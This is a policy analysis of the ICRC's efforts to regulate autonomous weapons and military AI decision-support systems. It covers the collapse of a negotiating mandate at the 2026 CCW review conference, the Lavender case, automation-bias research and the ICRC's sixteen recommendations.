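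The ICRC proposed a clause to fill each gap. The first, a new paragraph 35 bis, would prohibit states in all circumstances from developing and using LAWS that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile otherwise represents one or more persons. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines uses the same three nouns to define them. Applied to autonomous weapons, they give negotiators a fairly clear test based on what sets the weapon off. A tank's profile does not represent a person, so the clause preserves the ICRC's exception for crewed vehicles. The second clause, 36(b) bis, would add to the measures on human control that "the use of LAWS is restricted to military objectives by nature". In 2021 the ICRC had offered this limit only as an example, but its demand hardened as the provision disappeared from the draft.

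Even so, the ICRC called the draft a "strong and sufficient basis" for negotiations. It reasoned that the draft fulfilled the GGE's mandate and recorded where states had converged, and that negotiators could add the missing provisions later. It wanted the November conference to receive the whole draft and issue a mandate to negotiate in 2027.

This was a sensible tactic, because if the ICRC had made the ban on targeting people a condition for starting negotiations, opponents could have cited its objections as proof that the text was not ready. But a ban that could not get into a draft by consensus seems unlikely to get into a treaty that way. The ICRC was relying on negotiations to create pressure that the expert talks had not.

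### The second appeal and the September report

On 25 August 2026 Guterres and Spoljaric renewed their appeal. It was too late to ask for a treaty by the end of the year, so they asked states to start negotiating one. They called the November conference "the clearest path available" to a decision to negotiate and did not set a new deadline for the treaty.

At a UN Geneva press briefing that day, a journalist asked about a report that an AI-guided weapon had killed three civilians in Ukraine. Neither the UN's representative nor Laurent Gisel, who heads the ICRC's unit on arms and the conduct of hostilities, could comment on it. Gisel repeated that nobody had confirmed the use of such a weapon against people, though he said developments were heading that way. He also said that any treaty would face a practical difficulty because operators can run some weapons either by remote control or autonomously.

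The GGE met for the last time the following week. On 4 September, its final day, Le Poidevin (2026), in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome*, reported for Reuters that US and Russian resistance had put agreement in doubt. The group did adopt a report, but by Løvold's account the United States and Russia had heavily watered it down. The final text was weaker than the draft, which the ICRC had asked the GGE to strengthen or at least preserve.

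In October the argument shifted from the text to the mandate. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. On 23 October Elmer Schialer, the Peruvian ambassador who was to chair the relevant committee at the conference, proposed a slower schedule, with 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Løvold reported that the United States and Russia preferred open-ended discussions leading to voluntary guidelines. Stop Killer Robots said in advance that states should reject a mandate for anything less than a protocol as a waste of resources.

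### The Seventh Review Conference

The conference opened in Geneva on Monday 16 November, and Russia blocked its agenda on the first day. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said the dispute concerned the European Union's right to speak as an observer (Deen, 2026, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*). Russia had used much the same tactic in November 2024, and the parties responded as they had then, by meeting informally. According to Rauf, they never formally adopted an agenda or rules of procedure.

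*'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States then proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. Two EU diplomats said that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules. France wanted a "hybrid document" with binding and non-binding parts, and Germany wanted an "international instrument" rather than a binding protocol. But a clear majority backed a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. The ICRC had also asked for binding rules within a year.

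*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened next. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts of the proposal were in square brackets, which mark wording that states have not agreed. Someone had suggested replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", which would have repeated the GGE's old mandate. Another sentence implied that the protocol would mainly clarify or codify existing law and add new rules only "where necessary".

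On Friday afternoon the proposal on the screen was for a "framework protocol". Few delegates seemed to know what that meant under a convention that is already a framework for protocols. Overnight the proposal changed to a protocol, then to an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions and "the presumption of a protocol", and then to the same instrument without the presumption. By about two in the morning it was to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", and no longer specified whether the instrument would be binding. Russia reportedly still objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed by half past three. Delegates in the corridors said the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind.

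The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on these weapons under IHL, and a group of governmental experts will report back in 2028. A Brazilian diplomat said Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria conceded in the final hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

Løvold considered the result a non-committal process that let Russia or the United States veto binding rules. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called it a "significant achievement" but conceded that one could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to an Associated Press story in KSL's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*. Her praise is partly justified, because the new mandate covers an instrument rather than only its elements, and two years is much less than the five that the United States wanted. A diplomat told Reuters that a protocol "remains a possibility", but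 it was already possible under the old mandate, and Russia had removed the words that would have made it an obligation.

The ICRC (2026) said it regretted that the conference had failed to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" for a legally binding instrument. In a passage quoted by the Associated Press, it recalled that it and many others had for years urged states to ensure that "life-and-death decisions are never handed over to machines". Cordula Droege, its chief legal officer, said it would be "much more difficult to put the genie back in the bottle" if states left these weapons unregulated, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns* (2026). *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December, called for a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous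 weapons, the provision missing from the August draft.

### Where a treaty could still come from

The ICRC had made its case for the CCW in a June 2026 advocacy paper, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*. Its main precedent was the CCW's fourth protocol, which banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before their use became widespread. That ban shows that the forum can act early and by consensus, but it was easy to agree on. The protocol covers only lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and still allows rangefinders and target designators, so armed forces gave up little. The United States, which had been developing blinding lasers, changed its policy a few weeks before the protocol was adopted. Autonomy, by contrast, is useful in many kinds of weapon, including some that armed forces already rely on, and the American position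 on it has been moving in the opposite direction.

Anti-personnel mines are the closer parallel. In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their rules on mines but would not ban them. Canada then invited willing states to negotiate a ban outside the convention, and 122 of them signed it in Ottawa in December 1997. Norway led a similar effort on cluster munitions, the Oslo Process, which produced a treaty in 2008. Rauf told Deen that states committed to binding rules were increasingly prepared to take this course on autonomous weapons, and Løvold thinks they have no other option. Rauf thought that whether they did so would depend on whether the CCW achieved anything in 2027 and 2028 and whether the pro-treaty majority had the will to leave.

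The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan never joined the mine ban treaty. Between December 2025 and February 2026, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland ceased to be parties. All five border Russia and argued that they could not give up a defensive weapon that Russia was free to use. The ICRC's June paper lists landmines among the weapons that treaties have successfully banned or restricted, and does not mention the withdrawals. About 160 states remain in the treaty, but governments that feel threatened have shown that they will leave a ban that does not bind their likely enemy.

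By the ICRC's definition, a mine is a rudimentary autonomous weapon, so the five withdrawing countries have just rejected the oldest existing ban on autonomous weapons that target people. Four of them, all but Finland, also co-sponsor the American draft articles. A new ban might be even harder to sustain. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a drone that needs an operator's approval to strike may differ only in software from one that does not.

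The General Assembly offers a route between the other two. It decides by vote, and it includes the dozens of countries that are not in the CCW. In 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a conference that required consensus, and the Assembly adopted the same text by vote within days. The United States voted for that treaty, but on autonomous weapons both it and Russia would probably stay out. Some of the 163 countries that supported the 2026 resolution might hesitate, because they voted for negotiations in the CCW, not for replacing it.

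Staying in the CCW keeps the main military powers in the negotiations, which is the best reason to try for two more years. A protocol binds only the states that accept it, so Russia could let others adopt one and remain outside, but it has chosen to prevent them from doing so. Unless Russia changes its mind, or the majority tests the argument that the convention's rules permit a vote, the likely result in 2028 is a voluntary text or none. A voluntary text could do some harm to the ICRC's case if it endorsed the looser American test of what commanders must know before they activate a weapon.

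A ban on targeting people with autonomous weapons therefore has a much better chance outside the CCW, because its opponents could not veto it there. It would bind fewer of the countries that can build these weapons, but its members could still stop making and exporting them. That might make the weapons harder for armed groups to obtain, though suppliers outside the treaty could still sell to them. Turkey, where the Kargu-2 drones found in Libya were made, was among the countries resisting binding rules in November.

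## AI that advises commanders

The treaty the ICRC wants would leave out much of military AI, including decision-support systems. These systems analyse data and give commanders assessments, predictions or recommendations, but a person takes the decision. The ICRC has written about them since 2019. It wants limits on how armed forces build and use them but has not asked for a treaty about them.

### From sensor data to an order to attack

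The ICRC's April 2025 *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* describes tools that combine satellite images, sensor data, social media posts and mobile phone signals. Suppose drone footage shows a truck beside a warehouse. One program might recognise the truck as a type that carries rockets, and another might link it to phones that enemy fighters have used. The system could then add the warehouse to a list of possible targets, rank it by military value, suggest a munition and estimate how many civilians a strike would kill. A commander reads the results and decides whether to attack.

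According to HCSS (2025), a think tank in The Hague, armed forces often use such systems to identify people and objects, choose weapons and estimate collateral damage. Other systems recommend whom to detain, predict what the enemy will do, or plan supplies and repairs. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, observe that commanders are especially interested in help at the operational level of war, where they must absorb a lot of information quickly.

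The ICRC worries that an error early in this process can spread. If three programs in a chain are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 86% of the time. In practice, the later programs may be right less often because they treat the earlier mistake as fact. If the truck was carrying furniture, the warehouse should never have been on the list, and a careful estimate of the casualties would not reveal this.

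### Approval in twenty seconds

The ICRC defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and strikes targets without human intervention. In its 2026 FAQ, the ICRC accepts that a decision-support system may feed information to a weapon, but says the result is not an autonomous weapon "where there is a human decision-maker".

In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine that the Israeli army had used an AI system called Lavender in the war in Gaza, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to check that the target was a man. The officers also said the army knew the system was wrong in about 10%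 of cases. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It said the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that its analysts had to examine each target independently.

If the officers' account is right, one person could have approved all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or roughly five working weeks, and about 3,700 of the names would have been mistakes. The list contained possible targets, and the army did not strike everyone on it. Lavender would still not be an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, because a person approved each target and the definition sets no minimum time for that decision.

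The time a person takes to approve an attack matters much more under existing law than under the proposed treaty. The ICRC writes that someone who launches an attack based solely on a system's output is effectively "a human rubber stamp", and has not assessed whether the attack is lawful using all the information reasonably available. A hasty approval can therefore keep a weapon outside the proposed treaty and still violate IHL.

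An army could therefore get around the ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people by adding a button to such a weapon and ordering someone to keep pressing it. The ICRC could count only careful approval as human intervention, but then the same weapon would be autonomous or not depending on how attentive its operator was that day, which would be very hard to verify. The two cases also differ because the hurried officer knows whom the strike will hit and could look more closely, whereas the user of an autonomous weapon doesn't know which target it will find. The distinction is a reasonable way to decide which weapons a treaty should ban, but a poor guide to how much danger civilians are in.

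The ICRC named neither Lavender nor Israel in its 2025 submission or its 2026 list of questions. It came closest in its *UN Security Council* statement of September 2025, in which Cordula Droege said that "today's most technologically sophisticated conflicts" had brought widespread and indiscriminate devastation. She did not say which conflicts she meant. This fits the ICRC's usual practice of raising violations with the parties in private.

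### How readily people defer to software

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output even when other available information calls it into question. The ICRC's main worry about decision-support systems is that this bias will turn human approval into a formality. The ICRC, citing a 2024 expert consultation it held with the Geneva Academy, says the bias is especially strong under pressure and stress, which are hard to avoid in war.

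*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports two experiments with several hundred people. Participants briefly saw a series of images, each with a symbol that marked it as an enemy or a civilian. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol and said whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer before they decided whether to fire a simulated missile. The robot's advice was random. When it disagreed, participants changed their answer about two-thirds of the time, and their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the same as guessing.

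The participants were not soldiers and nobody's life was at stake, although the researchers showed them pictures of drone strike victims to make them take the task seriously. Because the advice was random, the experiments also make deference look worse than it often is. A person who is right 70% of the time would do better by always following a system that is right 90% of the time. But someone who always follows the system is no safeguard, because all of its mistakes will get through. The experiments give good reason to doubt that a person's approval is an independent check, but they can't show how often officers with real intelligence files would catch an error.

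In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied who is most likely to defer to AI advice. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the bias levelled off among people who knew the most. This supports the ICRC's demand for training, but it also suggests that a short introductory course could make soldiers trust a system more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

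### The sixteen recommendations

The ICRC set out its general approach in a 2019 paper, *AI and machine learning in armed conflict*, which it updated in 2021. It called the approach "human-centred" because it starts from the people whom AI may affect and stresses the duties of the people who use AI or order its use. The ICRC's 2024 expert report, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, applied this approach to military decision-making. It accepted that decision-support systems do not make decisions, but found that they "directly and often significantly influence" the people who do. In August 2024, Zhou and Greipl warned in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, a post on the ICRC's law and policy blog, that the way these systems work could erode human judgement.

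The ICRC turned these concerns into sixteen recommendations in an annex to the 2025 submission. It calls them preliminary and says that the list is not exhaustive. In shortened form, they are:

1. States and parties to conflicts must preserve human control and judgement in decisions that put people's life, liberty or dignity at risk.
2. Developers should design interfaces that do not overwhelm users, that explain how inputs lead to outputs, and that let users challenge a result.
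3. Developers and users should make sure that the data are reliable, ethically sourced and representative, including data on where civilians are and how they move.
4. Developers and users should reduce bias related to gender, race, ethnicity and disability.
5. Developers should test systems in realistic conditions, which include civilians, enemy deception and users who trust the system too much.
6. Developers should test a system again if its use or function changes or if it performs badly in war, and users should have access to a record of the tests' limitations.
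7. States must include a system in their legal reviews of weapons if it is part of a weapon or of the process for using one. They should consider reviewing all systems that inform decisions to use force or detain people.
8. States and developers should consider designing systems specifically to protect civilians.
9. Users should first ask whether they need such a system at all, and must never put one into the command and control of nuclear weapons.
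10. Nobody may use these systems to produce target profiles or recommendations that feed directly into autonomous weapons aimed at people.
11. States need to adapt their doctrine and procedures to the risks of these systems.
12. Armed forces should teach users how a system works, where it is weak, and how to resist automation bias.
13. Users must check outputs against all other information reasonably available, and must not base a legal assessment on the output alone.
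14. States must make sure that these systems do not worsen the treatment of detainees, and the detaining authorities should stay in direct contact with them.
15. Armed forces should consider deliberately slowing down some decisions, a practice known as tactical patience.
16. Users should review how a system performed and how it affected civilians, and suspend a faulty one until they have corrected, retested and reviewed it.

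The ICRC uses "must" in only six of these (1, 7, 9, 10, 13 and 14) and mostly "should" in the rest. Some of the six restate legal duties that the ICRC believes already exist, but number 10 depends on a ban that states have not agreed to.

The thirteenth is the most useful for the Lavender case because it concerns what the officer checked, not how long the check took. An officer who confirms only that the target is a man has relied on the system for everything else. The ICRC asks users to cross-check the output against other intelligence, anticipating that an army might say the output already combines every available source. Cross-checking works only if users can see the underlying material and have time to read it.

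### Nuclear weapons and cyber operations

The ICRC would exclude decision-support systems altogether from only one military function, nuclear command and control. It has said elsewhere that it is "extremely alarmed" by the suggestion of using AI there. It gives few reasons in the submission, but its general concerns apply especially strongly to nuclear weapons. It thinks faster decisions increase the risk of miscalculation and escalation. Several of its other safeguards would also be of little use, because there are hardly any real data on nuclear war to train or test a system with, and a review after a mistaken launch would come too late.

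In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, which still allows AI to advise the people who decide. The ICRC's rule would forbid that advice too. By 2026 the ICRC was saying that this use of AI "must be prohibited", without specifying whether it wanted a treaty to prohibit it.

The ICRC is less definite about cyber operations. AI can find weaknesses in software and ways to exploit them, and it can carry out attacks by itself. The ICRC fears this will lead to indiscriminate attacks, damage to civilian infrastructure and uncontrolled escalation. It also worries about AI-generated text, audio and video that incites violence or disrupts humanitarian work. In its 2025 submission, the ICRC asked states to apply existing law and to consider whether that law is sufficient. In 2026 it went slightly further and said new rules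 would be necessary if states interpreted the existing ones in ways that weakened the protection they provide.

The staff and property of the technology companies that provide such systems are civilian in principle, and the law protects them from attack. But a company's data centre can become a military objective if armed forces use it. The ICRC discusses these risks with companies and encourages them to assess how armies might use their products.

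### Whether better information spares civilians

Commanders have to verify their targets and estimate civilian harm before they attack, and software may help with both. In some countries computers already help estimate civilian casualties, and commanders treat the result as one source of information among several. The ICRC thinks that AI could gather public information about where civilians are in a city, help planners choose a less destructive weapon, or recognise the emblems that mark hospitals and ambulances. Unlike an autonomous weapon, such a tool can add to what a commander knows about a particular target.

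The ICRC's doubts are about how armies use these tools in practice. *Algorithms of war* (Stewart and Hinds, 2023) had already questioned the claimed benefits for civilians and the value of a faster pace. If a system saves an hour of analysis, officers can use that hour to check the target again or to attack more targets. The recommendation on tactical patience is meant to encourage checking, but it only asks armed forces to "consider" such patience, and an army that believes its enemy is speeding up will be reluctant to wait.

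Droege gave the Security Council a more sweeping answer, saying that promoters of new weapons had always claimed they would be more humane. She cited chemical weapons in the First World War and blinding lasers in the 1980s. The comparison is a fair warning about sales claims, but the lasers are a weak example of harm because states banned them early. Her point about devastation in recent wars is also less conclusive than it sounds, because the same armies might have done as much damage without AI. Destruction depends on how many targets an army attacks, which bombs it uses and how many civilian deaths it accepts.

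The ICRC gives a better answer in its 2026 list of questions, where it writes that these systems can never improve targeting policies that themselves violate IHL and will only reproduce the harm faster and on a larger scale. Abraham's sources said, for example, that early in the war the army allowed strikes expected to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant. Under such a rule, an accurate casualty estimate would not save anyone as long as the number stayed within the limit. The Israeli military said that it assessed proportionality for each strike.

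To settle the matter, researchers would need to compare strikes by the same forces under the same rules, with and without the software. The reviews in the ICRC's sixteenth recommendation could produce some of this evidence, but the ICRC does not ask armies to publish them.

### Why the ICRC has not asked for a treaty

The 2025 submission takes existing IHL as the starting point for all military AI. It allows for new legal instruments, operational guidance or policy measures "where necessary", and says their form may vary with how the AI is used. It calls for a binding treaty only for autonomous weapons.

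The difference follows largely from the ICRC's view of who makes the legal judgement. A person using a decision-support system can still assess the particular attack, and the law already sets out what that person must do. The dangers come from poor data, bad design, haste and misplaced trust, which testing and training can reduce. Decision-support systems are also too varied for a single set of prohibitions, since the term covers both software that recommends whom to kill and software that orders spare parts.

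But the ICRC argued for a treaty on autonomous weapons partly because governments read the same rules differently, and they also do so with AI that advises commanders. Armies can disagree about whether 20 seconds is enough to verify a target. A binding rule against relying on a system's output alone would be more practical than a treaty that set a minimum number of seconds, which would be pointless because an officer can wait without thinking. The ICRC has already drafted most of this rule in its thirteenth recommendation.

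For now the ICRC wants states to keep talking about military AI, and Droege asked them to hold structured discussions in both the Security Council and the General Assembly. On 24 November 2026, days after the Geneva conference ended, Mirjana Spoljaric told the Council that no weapon, technology or "method of war" should take the fighting out of human control, according to the ICRC (2026). The ICRC's legal definition of a "method" of warfare includes software that influences how armed forces use their weapons, so her demand also applies to decision-support systems. An informal group of experts on technology, peace and security had met for the Council for the first time six days before her speech, according to UN News' *Security Council LIVE* (2026). The group may consider the ICRC's recommendations, but either Russia or the United States could veto any binding resolution that resulted.
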